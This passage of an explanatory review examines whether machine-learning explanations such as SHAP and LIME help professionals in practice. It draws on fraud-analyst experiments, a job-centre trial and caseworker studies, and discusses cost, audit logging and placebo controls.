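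How much effort a company puts into explanations seems to depend on how serious a mistake would be. In the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, explanations were a firm requirement for some projects in finance, medicine and recruitment. News organisations have less at stake with each recommendation. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) spoke to 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *LA Times*. Seven personalised the news for their readers, but explanations were rarely a priority, and daily operations usually came first. Some organisations had visualisation tools that helped engineers discuss the system with the newsroom.

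Explanation tools are also reaching people who can't program. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to DashAI, a tool that lets people train models through menus, and tested them with 10 novices and 10 experts. All 20 opened the explanation screen, and 16 produced and analysed a SHAP explanation. Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts, who wanted more detail, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

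These success rates are much higher than those in Kaur and colleagues' study, but the tasks were easier because participants had to generate and interpret explanations, not find faults planted in the data. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but they had no comparison group without explanations, and the answers to their trust questionnaire were not very consistent with each other. The novices' greater trust also may not be a good thing, since in the 2020 survey the people with the least experience of machine learning were the most willing to put a faulty model into use.

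### The cost of one explanation

Large language models have made the insurer's problem with speed worse. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, SHAP reruns the model on 500 altered inputs for each explanation and LIME on 5,000. That is manageable for a small model on a company's own computer, and the SHAP software has a much faster routine for models built from decision trees. But if the model runs on another company's servers, every run is a paid request. If each request takes half a second and the provider allows 50 at once, a SHAP explanation takes 5 seconds and a LIME explanation takes 50 seconds. Explaining 10,000 predictions a day with SHAP would need 5 million extra requests a day.

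Rawal and colleagues propose fitting one simple model to records of past inputs and outputs, which needs no extra requests to the original model. Once fitted for a language model they could run themselves, it could produce about 13 million explanations in the time SHAP took for one. However, its scores measure how much knowing an input should change a person's guess about the output, whereas SHAP's measure how the output shifts when the input changes. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, the new method scored age as lowering the predicted risk, while SHAP scored it as raising the risk. Both can be right, but the two charts look alike, and few of the data scientists in the 2020 survey could have said what either one was measuring.

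Other complaints are more practical. Ten of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues lacked the computing power or data they needed. Dhaini and colleagues heard about poorly maintained software libraries, and interviewees in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) mentioned delays and unstable results on large datasets.

### Running explanations as a service

A company that wants to give explanations to several groups every day needs something closer to a software service than the slow script a data scientist can tolerate on her own laptop. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for such a service. It has separate parts for the user interface, the explanation methods, the models and the data, and a fifth part that passes requests between them and enforces the rules.

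The first requirement is speed. Research on how people use computers suggests that waiting more than about a second interrupts their train of thought, and many explanation methods take longer than that. X-SYS therefore does the slow calculations in advance and stores the results. This works well for predictions the company already has on file, but it helps less with what-if questions, because the system can't calculate the answers until the user chooses which values to try.

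Different users also need different access. A developer may need to see inside the model, while a customer should get a short explanation that reveals nothing about anyone else. The insurer's plan to show drivers the past customers who affected their premiums could have exposed those customers' records. In X-SYS, every request goes through the fifth part, which can check who is asking and keep a log.

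Explanation methods also change, and a company won't want to rebuild its whole explanation system each time. The parts of X-SYS exchange messages in fixed formats, so engineers can change one part without changing the others. For instance, they could replace LIME with SHAP and keep the same bar chart, because both return one score per input feature. A counterfactual explanation would still need a new screen, because it consists of a changed case instead of a list of scores.

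The last requirement is to record which model and data produced each explanation. In a hypothetical case, an insurer refuses any applicant who scores 60 or more. In January, its model gives one applicant 10 points for each of three earlier claims and 35 points for everything else, for a total of 65. In March, the insurer retrains the model, which then gives only 4 points per claim. In April, staff delete one of the applicant's claims because it was entered by mistake. In June, an auditor asks why the insurer refused the applicant.

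An engineer uses SHAP to work out how much an applicant's earlier claims contributed to a model's score. SHAP compares each input with its average in a reference sample, in this case a set of recent applicants. For a model that adds up points, the contribution of earlier claims is the points per claim multiplied by the difference between the applicant's number of claims and the sample average. That average was one claim in January's sample and two in June's, so the result depends on which sample the engineer uses.

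| Model | Applicant's record | Reference sample | Score | Share for earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | June | June | 43, accept | 0 |
| January | June | June | 55, accept | 0 |
| January | January | June | 65, refuse | 10 |
| January | January | January | 65, refuse | 20 |

If the engineer used everything from June, they would be explaining an acceptance that never happened. Restoring the old model isn't enough, because the applicant's record has changed too. Restoring the old record as well gives the right decision, but the claims seem to matter half as much as they did in January. Only the last row gives the explanation the insurer would have seen at the time.

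The log therefore has to link each decision to saved copies of the model, the record and the reference sample, and to the explanation method and its settings. LIME, and SHAP when it relies on random samples, can give slightly different results each time, so reproducing an explanation exactly also requires the same random numbers.

Saving an explanation with every decision in January would be simpler, but the insurer would then pay for thousands of explanations that nobody ever asks for, and a saved explanation can't answer follow-up questions. An important question for the auditor is whether the mistaken claim changed the decision. The second row of the table shows that it did, because January's model would have accepted the applicant with two claims. The insurer can only find out that the typing error caused the refusal if it has kept the old model.

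X-SYS is still mostly a design. Labarta and colleagues demonstrate it on one system, SemanticLens, which lets users search an image model's internal components by keyword and strengthen or weaken them. In their example, a model fails to recognise a melanoma because the picture has the word "regular" on it. When the user finds the component that responds to text and switches it off, the model gives the right answer. This is debugging, which is also what explanations were mainly used for in 2020.

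SemanticLens prepares its slow calculations in advance, but Labarta and colleagues do not report its speed under realistic load. They leave closer work on access control, audit logs and version tracking for later, so they have not yet shown the system handling a case like the January refusal. They also did not test it with users, and they say its effect on people's understanding and its benefit to the engineers who would build such systems are unproven.

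## Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Fraud analysts have much less time to study an explanation than data scientists do. At one large online retailer, analysts spend around a minute on each order, and a model already in production determines which orders they see. Researchers tested explanations there twice, with the same three professional analysts. After the second test, which used a different set-up, the researchers judged explanations much less favourably.

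### Which orders reach an analyst

The retailer's model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that together give each order a risk score from 0 to 1000. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the retailer uses these scores. The system approves orders below 500, declines orders above 617, and sends those in between to analysts. Of 231,362 transactions from autumn 2019, 82.1% scored below this range and 3.2% above it, which left roughly 34,000 for analysts to review in eight weeks. Under its own rules, the retailer also sends analysts a small share of orders from outside the range.

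For each order, an analyst sees the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who investigates further and may contact the customer. About 15% of the orders in the second experiment were fraudulent, matching the actual rate.

It is hard for an explanation to help here because the system has already dealt with the clear cases. A SHAP chart for a score of 560 gives the analyst the reasons for a score that does little to show whether the case is fraud.

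### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts judge past orders in three stages, with more information at each stage. The analysts judged 200 orders from the order data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 each from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows an order down each decision tree and credits each input on the path with the change in score at that point.

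All three explanations appeared in the same format, a list of the six most important inputs in everyday wording, with red for inputs that raised the risk score and green for those that lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Average time | Accuracy recalculated for 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 77.0% |
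| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | 72.1% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 80.5% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 78.1% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 79.5% |

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the order data alone. Adding the score saved 15 seconds per order but lowered accuracy by 11 points. This made them barely better than guessing, because half the orders in the experiment were fraudulent. Explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy.

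The statistical evidence for this is weak. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a drop that large about 8 times in 100, which passes the 10% cut-off that Jesus and colleagues used but not the more common 5%. The gain from adding explanations to the score passed neither cut-off. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the 2021 team had reported that explanations significantly increased accuracy, but the 2021 paper reports no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

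The three methods also explained the same order differently. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of the inputs they listed. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts liked LIME least, possibly because its explanations were repetitive.

A bigger problem is that Jesus and colleagues deliberately picked equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine orders, whereas most orders an analyst normally sees are genuine. The analysts approved at least three-quarters of the orders at every stage, which is reasonable when 15% are fraudulent but costly when half are.

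The last column of the table is a recalculation, not a result from the study. It assumes that the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of good orders at the real fraud rate. For the data alone, that gives 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3% = 77.0%. All three explanations then score higher than the data alone, which was the best condition in the experiment. This isn't evidence that explanations work, because the analysts might have behaved differently with fewer frauds. But since the ranking changes with the mix of orders, it is a poor guide to which screen the retailer should use.

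Accuracy is also an odd target for this job. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved every order without looking would be right 85% of the time.

### Counting dollars instead of mistakes

For the 2024 experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{good orders declined}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v\;+\sum_{\text{frauds approved}}\alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all good orders}}(1+\lambda)\,v}$$

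Here *v* is the value of an order in dollars, and λ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of that order. When an analyst wrongly declines an order, the customer may still pay another way or come back later, so β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the future spending. The cost per dollar of approving a fraudulent order is α, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the card processor's fee, and the risk that lax checks will attract more fraud or bring penalties.

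In an illustrative case, the weights are λ = 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and α = 2, and an analyst wrongly declines a genuine $100 order, correctly approves a genuine $300 order and wrongly approves a $200 fraud. The declined order costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 1) × $100 = $60, and the fraud costs 2 × $200 = $400. With perfect decisions, the two genuine orders would have been worth (1 + 1) × $400 = $800, so the regret is ($60 + $400) / $800 = 57.5%.

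If the fraud had been for $20, it would have cost only $40, and the regret would have been 100 / 800 = 12.5%. The analyst's accuracy would still have been one correct decision out of three.

For the retailer, the researchers used λ = 3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and α = 3, based on the data and the analysts' advice. (The paper prints α as −3 because it is a loss, but the formula works only with the positive number.) With these weights, each dollar of approved fraud costs $3 and each dollar of wrongly declined orders costs 80 cents, so approving one $200 fraud is as bad as declining $750 of genuine orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that their findings held when they tried other weights.

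### The 2024 experiment

The same three analysts took part, with orders they had not seen before. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, and the analysts could escalate an order as well as approve or decline it. The researchers assumed that a senior colleague would judge every escalated order correctly but take ten minutes on each. They used 500 orders in each condition, up from 200 or 300, and added two conditions with fake explanations. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

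| What the analysts saw | PDR | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
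| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score raised accuracy by almost six points but hardly changed the money lost. Analysts with the score declined fewer good orders, but they caught about the same share of frauds as before, and a missed fraud costs more than a declined good order.

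The score also made decisions 28 seconds faster on average, but most of this saving depends on the assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. The analysts' own time fell by only about 6 seconds per order.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference in PDR, accuracy or escalations between showing the score alone and adding an explanation from any of the three methods. SHAP slowed decisions by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, both statistically significant, while LIME's 6-second delay could be due to chance. If the delay from SHAP persisted over the roughly 34,000 orders in the review band, it would add about 150 hours of staff time in eight weeks.

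Excluding the time for escalations, the analysts spent about 38 seconds on an order with the score alone, 48 with SHAP, and 49 with either TreeInterpreter or random inputs. Reading six more lines seems to take about ten seconds, whether or not they mean anything. LIME took only 42 seconds, perhaps because analysts could skim the inputs it kept repeating.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. The share of orders on which they said they were sure of their decision was over 10 percentage points higher with real explanations than with the score alone, and they rated their information more highly. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the explanations would have looked successful.

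All three analysts had the data alone first, then the score, then explanations, which complicates some of these comparisons. Practice may account for some of the score's apparent benefit. It can't explain why the analysts became slower when they were given explanations, but unfamiliarity with the explanations might, especially for SHAP, which was the first type they used.

### What placebo explanations add

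The random and irrelevant lists are placebo explanations, the control that Pičulin and colleagues found missing from most user studies. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) traces the idea to the psychology experiment in which people accepted empty reasons, and describes a proposal to compare explanations with placebos instead of with no explanation.

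In the fraud experiment, the placebos led to about the same PDR as the real explanations, and the real explanations did not improve on the score alone. If SHAP had beaten the score alone but only matched the random list, the retailer could have had the same benefit without computing SHAP values.

However, the analysts could tell the placebos from real explanations. They rated the information much lower with the placebos than with the score alone, although they had the same order data and score in both conditions. Their confidence also fell back to about its level with the score alone, so the extra confidence from real explanations must have come from the explanations' content. The analysts presumably recognised sensible-looking inputs, but this did not improve their decisions.

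In a puzzle-solving test described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), satisfaction again did not predict performance, though the pattern was different. People were about equally satisfied with placebo and useful explanations, but only the useful ones led to better scores. Lay participants may find it harder than fraud analysts do to spot an empty explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to explanations written by a language model, which turned SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into fluent text. Two language models stood in for human readers. The explanations did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. They raised the readers' confidence, but a placebo text had a similar effect. Because the readers were not people, the result is weak evidence of how an analyst would respond.

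### Four requirements for a sound test

Amarasinghe and colleagues set out four requirements for testing whether an explanation is useful in practice:

1. The task is the one people do at work, and the measure of success reflects what their organisation wants to achieve.
2. The data come from that setting and keep its complications.
3. The participants do the job professionally.
4. The design isolates the incremental effect of the explanation, with suitable comparison groups, enough cases and a valid analysis.

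*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017), a well-known medical study, falls short on the last of these. The researchers replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthesiologists, who estimated the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. For some cases the doctors saw only the usual patient data, and for others they also saw a model's prediction with an explanation of the factors behind it.

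The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a doctor predicts a higher risk for a patient whose oxygen later falls than for one whose oxygen does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the system's help, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for predictions before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 for predictions during it.

These gains are large, but the prediction alone could account for all of them, because no doctor saw it without the explanation. The model on its own scored 0.83 and 0.81, so the doctors would have done better to copy its risk estimates and ignore everything else on the screen, including the explanation. The study is good evidence that the system as a whole can help anaesthesiologists, but it doesn't show whether the explanations contribute.

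| | Anaesthesia, 2017 | Fraud, 2021 | Fraud, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and measure | Estimating risk from recordings; AUC | Approve or decline; accuracy | Approve, decline or escalate; money lost |
| Data | Real operations | Real orders, but half of them fraudulent | Real orders at the real fraud rate |
| Participants | Five anaesthesiologists | Three fraud analysts | The same three analysts |
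| Comparison | No condition with the prediction alone | Score alone, but no placebo | Score alone and two placebos |

### How much the fraud result can settle

The 2024 experiment is the strongest of the three, but it has only three participants. Two of the researchers explain on AIhub that no other analysts were available and that these three had to fit the sessions around their normal work. Three people are too few to split into groups with and without explanations, so the researchers randomly assigned each order to a condition and adjusted their analysis of decision times for differences between the analysts. This guards against one unusually slow analyst distorting the result, but it can't show how analysts elsewhere would respond.

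The lack of evidence for a benefit also doesn't rule out a fairly large one. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to calculate 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' PDR. The intervals were 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Together, they mean that SHAP could have reduced PDR by about 2.4 percentage points or increased it by 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would cut the analysts' losses by a quarter, which would be valuable to a retailer.

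The numbers for frauds caught are even smaller. Of about 75 frauds in each condition, the analysts caught around 37 with the score alone and 29 with SHAP. The difference could easily be chance, but if it were real, it would matter more to the retailer than the lost seconds.

An earlier and simpler experiment makes a large benefit less likely. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, a collaboration with the Dutch bank Rabobank, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 students to check a model's predictions about people's incomes. The students were right 59% of the time with the confidence score alone and 61% after they also saw SHAP values. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. Students checking income predictions differ greatly from analysts checking orders, but the two results are consistent.

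There is also a reason to expect little from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. They calculate their scores from the order data and the model, so they can help an analyst notice or weigh what is already on her screen but can't give her a new fact about the order. To check how much explanations could help, Martin and colleagues trained more models to detect fraud from exactly the information the analysts had seen. These simulated users did no better with explanations than without them, within the margin of error. The simulation can't rule out a benefit for people, who take in information differently from a model and get tired, but running it before taking up the analysts' time would have been an easy way to learn that explanations might not help.

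Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, distinguish three quantities: the best result any decision-maker could achieve with an explanation, how much of that value people's existing decisions miss, and how much people's decisions actually improve when they see the explanation. The fraud experiments measured the third, and the simulated users give a rough idea of the first. When both are close to zero, a clearer chart is unlikely to help much.

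In Martin and colleagues' experiment, the model deciding alone would have lost between 10% and 16% of possible revenue, depending on the batch, while the analysts lost between 9% and 12% on the same orders. The analysts lost less in every batch, but the confidence intervals overlapped each time, so it isn't clear how much their reviews added at the moment of decision. Both figures are for past orders, and the experiment left out the feedback on their performance that analysts in the live system get over time.

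### Explanations designed for the job

All three methods in the experiments are general-purpose, and the analysts suggested changes that would suit their work better. They wanted to see how the highlighted inputs had matched past decisions, so they could learn when to trust the highlighting. They also wanted the software to use the explanation to put the relevant details first on the screen, instead of adding another panel to read.

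Martin and colleagues explored a more drastic version, which would hide everything about an order except the score and the six listed inputs. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated users' regret barely changed, from 7.1% to 7.2%, but with LIME it rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. Nobody has tried this on the analysts, and their interviews suggest a difficulty. A few inputs usually stand out in a fraudulent order, but an analyst approves a genuine one after finding nothing wrong, so no input matters much more than the others. A list of six inputs is therefore a poor summary of why she approved a genuine order, and most of the orders she sees are genuine.

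Newer systems replace the chart with text. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software in live use for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts who first received SHAP plots found them slow to read and needed to know how the model defined its inputs. The developers then added short summaries written by a language model, such as a note that payments into an account had suddenly risen well above normal. Analysts said these summaries helped them decide sooner whether to look more closely at an alert.

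The summaries fix a real problem with the plots, and the setting is an operational system rather than a set of old orders. But the evidence for them is what analysts said, and the retailer's analysts also spoke well of explanations that slowed them down. A fair test would have the money-mule analysts work with the score alone and with the summary, then compare their times and the number of mules they missed. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) goes further by having an AI agent investigate each case and write up the evidence, but acknowledges that a study with fraud analysts is still needed to find out whether the write-ups improve reviews or save time.

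## Counsellors in public job centres

The fraud analysts judged past orders, so their decisions affected no customers. Counsellors at six public job centres made live decisions in a randomised trial from October 2019 to June 2020. They used a model that rates how likely a newly unemployed person is to stay out of work. Three centres displayed the rating with an explanation, and three displayed it alone. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) used the trial to study how explanations affect counsellors' confidence.

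They describe the setting only as a European country, but it was almost certainly Portugal. The counsellors' screens were in Portuguese, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a tool at the Portuguese employment agency that gives the same three ratings.

### How the trial worked

1. A person who has lost their job registers at a job centre, which they must do to claim unemployment benefit. Whichever counsellor is free takes the case.
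2. The counsellor runs the model, which uses 89 inputs about the person and six about the job centre. It gives a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high for the risk of being involuntarily unemployed for a year or more.
3. In the three explanation centres, the screen also lists the six factors that SHAP ranks as most influential. A high rating comes with the six that did most to raise the risk, a low rating with the six that did most to lower it, and a medium rating with three of each.
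4. The counsellor keeps the rating or replaces it with their own.
5. The counsellor scores their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5.

The explanation centres had 79 counsellors and the other centres had 77. Both groups saw the model's rating, so the difference between them measures the effect of adding the explanation. The anaesthesia study could not measure that effect.

The explanations were one-sided, so a counsellor who saw a high rating received six reasons for it and none against it, even if the jobseeker had recent experience in a trade that was short of workers. The counsellors also never learned whether the ratings turned out to be right, so they had little chance to discover which explanations to distrust.

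### What the counsellors already believed

Wan and colleagues expected counsellors to become more confident when an explanation repeated what they already believed. This would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already thinks. For example, a counsellor who thinks that older people struggle to find work might feel surer of a high rating after seeing "aged over 56" on the list. But the list only describes how the model reached its rating, so the match doesn't make the rating more likely to be right.

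Nobody asked the counsellors what they believed. Instead, the researchers used LASSO, a type of regression that keeps only the strongest predictors, to find out which facts about a person best predicted the counsellor's final rating. They treated the seven that remained as the counsellors' beliefs:

- age
- being aged 36 to 45
- being over 56
- receiving social integration income, a minimum-income benefit
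- having lost a job because a contract ended
- earlier suspensions of benefit
- earlier long-term unemployment

For each case, they then counted how many of the seven were among the six factors SHAP picked out. The software had also run SHAP in the centres without explanations but had not displayed the result, so they could make the same count there.

The main weakness of this method is that counsellors saw the model's rating before they gave their own. If they mostly kept it, the regression would recover patterns in the model's ratings rather than the counsellors' beliefs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the regression describes the algorithm and the human together, but assume that it comes close to human judgement. A later paper on the same trial gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because its list of nine factors that drove the model's predictions includes five of the seven "beliefs".

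The count is also rough because three of the seven factors are versions of age. An explanation that lists both "age" and "over 56" gets two matches for what is probably one belief.

A second method was to examine when counsellors raised or lowered the model's rating, which is better evidence that they disagreed with it. Counsellors tended to raise the risk for people from outside the EU and people with only nine years of schooling, and to lower it for graduates and recent students. They also tended to lower it for people on social integration income, although in the first method this benefit strongly predicted a high final rating. This may be because the model had already rated these people as high risk, and counsellors can only move a high rating down.

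### Where the change in confidence came from

The main result is a difference in differences. Wan and colleagues calculated how much more confident counsellors were when an explanation shared many factors with their beliefs than when it shared few, then subtracted the same difference for the centres without explanations. They subtracted it because cases with many shared factors may be easier or harder to judge even without an explanation.

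The averages below follow from the regression results in the 2022 paper.

| Factors shared with counsellors' beliefs | Confidence with rating alone | Confidence with rating and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.878 | 3.628 | −0.250 |
| One or none | 3.753 | 3.709 | −0.044 |
| Two or fewer | 3.731 | 3.737 | +0.006 |
| Four or more | 3.734 | 3.768 | +0.034 |

Comparing four or more shared factors with none gives the largest estimate:

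$$(3.768-3.734)-(3.628-3.878)=0.034+0.250=0.284$$

The paper describes this as a relative increase in confidence. When the explanation matched four or more beliefs, counsellors who saw it were only 0.034 points more confident than those who saw the rating alone. Most of the 0.284 comes from the cases with no match, where counsellors who saw an explanation were a quarter of a point less confident. The trial therefore gives better evidence that explanations lower counsellors' confidence when they match none of their beliefs than that they raise it when they match many.

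Cases with no match also seem to have been rare. Judging by the standard errors, there were roughly 20 to 35 times as many cases with two or fewer shared factors as with none. When Wan and colleagues compared four or more shared factors with two or fewer, the estimate fell to 0.028 points on a five-point scale. It was barely significant at the 5% level in one of their tests and not significant in the other.

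With the second method, the effect was larger when counsellors raised a rating than when they lowered one. When they raised a rating, their relative confidence was 0.265 points higher if the explanation included at least two of the factors that tended to make them do so than if it included none. The corresponding difference for lowered ratings was 0.099 points. Being from outside the EU is one of the factors for raising a rating, so an explanation could make counsellors more confident in a harsher judgement about immigrants.

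### Six centres and 20 possible assignments

Wan and colleagues report that the 0.284 estimate would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They worked this out by shuffling the individual cases many times and recalculating the estimate after each shuffle. But the trial randomised job centres, because technical limits ruled out randomising individual counsellors, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six.

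A test that follows the actual randomisation would calculate the estimate for each of the 20 ways to choose three of the six centres, as if those three had received explanations. If explanations had no effect, each choice would be equally likely to give the largest estimate, so the real one would do so 1 time in 20. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 5%, or 10% if the test also counts equally large effects in the opposite direction. The result could not reach the 1% level, however many people registered at the six centres.

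Shuffling individual cases makes the result look more certain than it is because it ignores what people in the same centre have in common. Suppose explanations have no effect, but counsellors at one large centre usually score confidence at 4 for older people on benefits and 3 for everyone else, while counsellors at the other centres give nearly everybody a 4. If the large centre lands in the explanation group, confidence in that group will seem to rise with the number of shared factors. Shuffling spreads the large centre's cases over both groups, so this pattern almost disappears from the simulated results and the real estimate looks unusual by comparison.

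Wan and colleagues reply that differences between centres are very unlikely to explain the result, because the effect grows as the gap in shared factors widens. But the large centre's habit would produce the same pattern. The subtraction removes a centre's general tendency to give high scores, but not differences between centres in which cases counsellors feel sure about.

The centres also varied in size. One handled 62% of all registrations in the group without explanations, so the habits of its staff could have heavily influenced that group's results. The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but differed in how many people they saw each month.

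None of this proves that the effect is zero. The estimate of 0.284 would be reasonable evidence for the hypothesis if it were the largest of the 20 possible estimates, but the paper doesn't report whether it was.

### Whether the final ratings were right

Higher confidence is harmful only if the ratings don't justify it. The 2022 paper calls the extra confidence unwarranted but doesn't compare it with what happened to the people who registered. Two other papers on the trial looked at the quality of the decisions.

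Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, found that explanations slightly increased counsellors' confidence overall but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. The fraud analysts had similarly become more confident in their decisions without making better ones.

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) found more harm in a narrower set of cases. They used employment outcomes collected in December 2021, by which time everyone in the trial had either found work within a year or become long-term unemployed. They also identified a college education as one factor on which the model and the counsellors disagreed. The model tended to treat it as raising the risk, while the counsellors tended to lower the rating for graduates.

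The analysis covered 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six factors, the final ratings were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the centres with explanations. When it was, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points, for a total loss of about 14 points. The researchers suggest that a surprising factor draws the counsellor's attention away from everything else about the person.

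Most of the extra loss came from cases in which the counsellor overrode the model. Overriding a high rating was risky even without explanations. In the centres that had none, overridden ratings were right about 43 points less often than ones the counsellor kept, for people with similar risk scores and excluding cases where college education was a main factor. The explanations seem to have made counsellors worse at deciding when to override the model, which explanations are supposed to help with.

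The confidence results in the 2024 paper do not fit the original hypothesis very well. Counsellors who saw college education listed and kept the high rating became about 0.17 points more confident, even though the explanation contradicted what they were assumed to believe. Perhaps an unexpected reason can persuade someone who is willing to accept it.

The loss of accuracy is the most worrying finding from the trial, but it depends on the same six centres as the confidence results. The trial's timing may also have exaggerated the loss. High ratings were right about 8 points more often for people who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019, possibly because the pandemic kept people out of work who would normally have found jobs. In an ordinary year, the counsellors' optimism about graduates might have looked more sensible. Wan and colleagues limit the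 result to the trial period, and note that counsellors' beliefs could improve decisions if they contained information the model lacked.

### Job centres that show only a prediction

The trial left open what caseworkers do when a model agrees with them and whether their overrides are good decisions. Newer field evidence from employment services helps answer both questions, though most of it concerns predictions without explanations.

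*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment from 2013 and 2014 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. After the first meeting with a job seeker, caseworkers recorded how long they expected the person to be unemployed. The software then displayed its own prediction for a random half of each caseworker's cases. The experiment avoids weaknesses of the trial of explanations because the researchers asked for beliefs directly and randomised 3,183 job seekers instead of six centres.

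The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people predicted to be unemployed only briefly. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell, so agreeing with the model affected what caseworkers did as well as how they felt.

Confirmation bias could produce this pattern, but Arni and Körtner prefer a different explanation. If a supervisor can see that the model expected someone to find work quickly, a long spell of unemployment looks like the caseworker's fault. Caseworkers who want to avoid blame would therefore put more effort into the easy cases. The experiment didn't test this motive directly. In any case, the predictions should not have had much influence, because they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how long people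 were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses.

In Sweden, caseworkers decide whether a person should search for work alone or join a support programme. An algorithm recommends one of these options, and caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 of these decisions from 2022. Because the booking system matches people to caseworkers more or less at random, she could estimate what would have happened if the caseworkers had always followed the recommendation.

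Caseworkers' changes to the algorithm's recommendations worsened results on both of her measures. Among people left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, so caseworkers were giving slightly more of the support to people who needed it less. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. People whose caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often were also less likely to find work overall.

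The algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Rambjer found signs that caseworkers' bad predictions were only part of the problem. When caseworkers cited a person's good job prospects as the reason for an override, they chose better than chance, so some of their other overrides probably served different aims.

The Swedish study doesn't show whether caseworkers would override more wisely if they knew the reasons for each recommendation, because nobody in it saw any reasons. In the trial of explanations, the overrides got worse.

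### What child welfare screeners asked for

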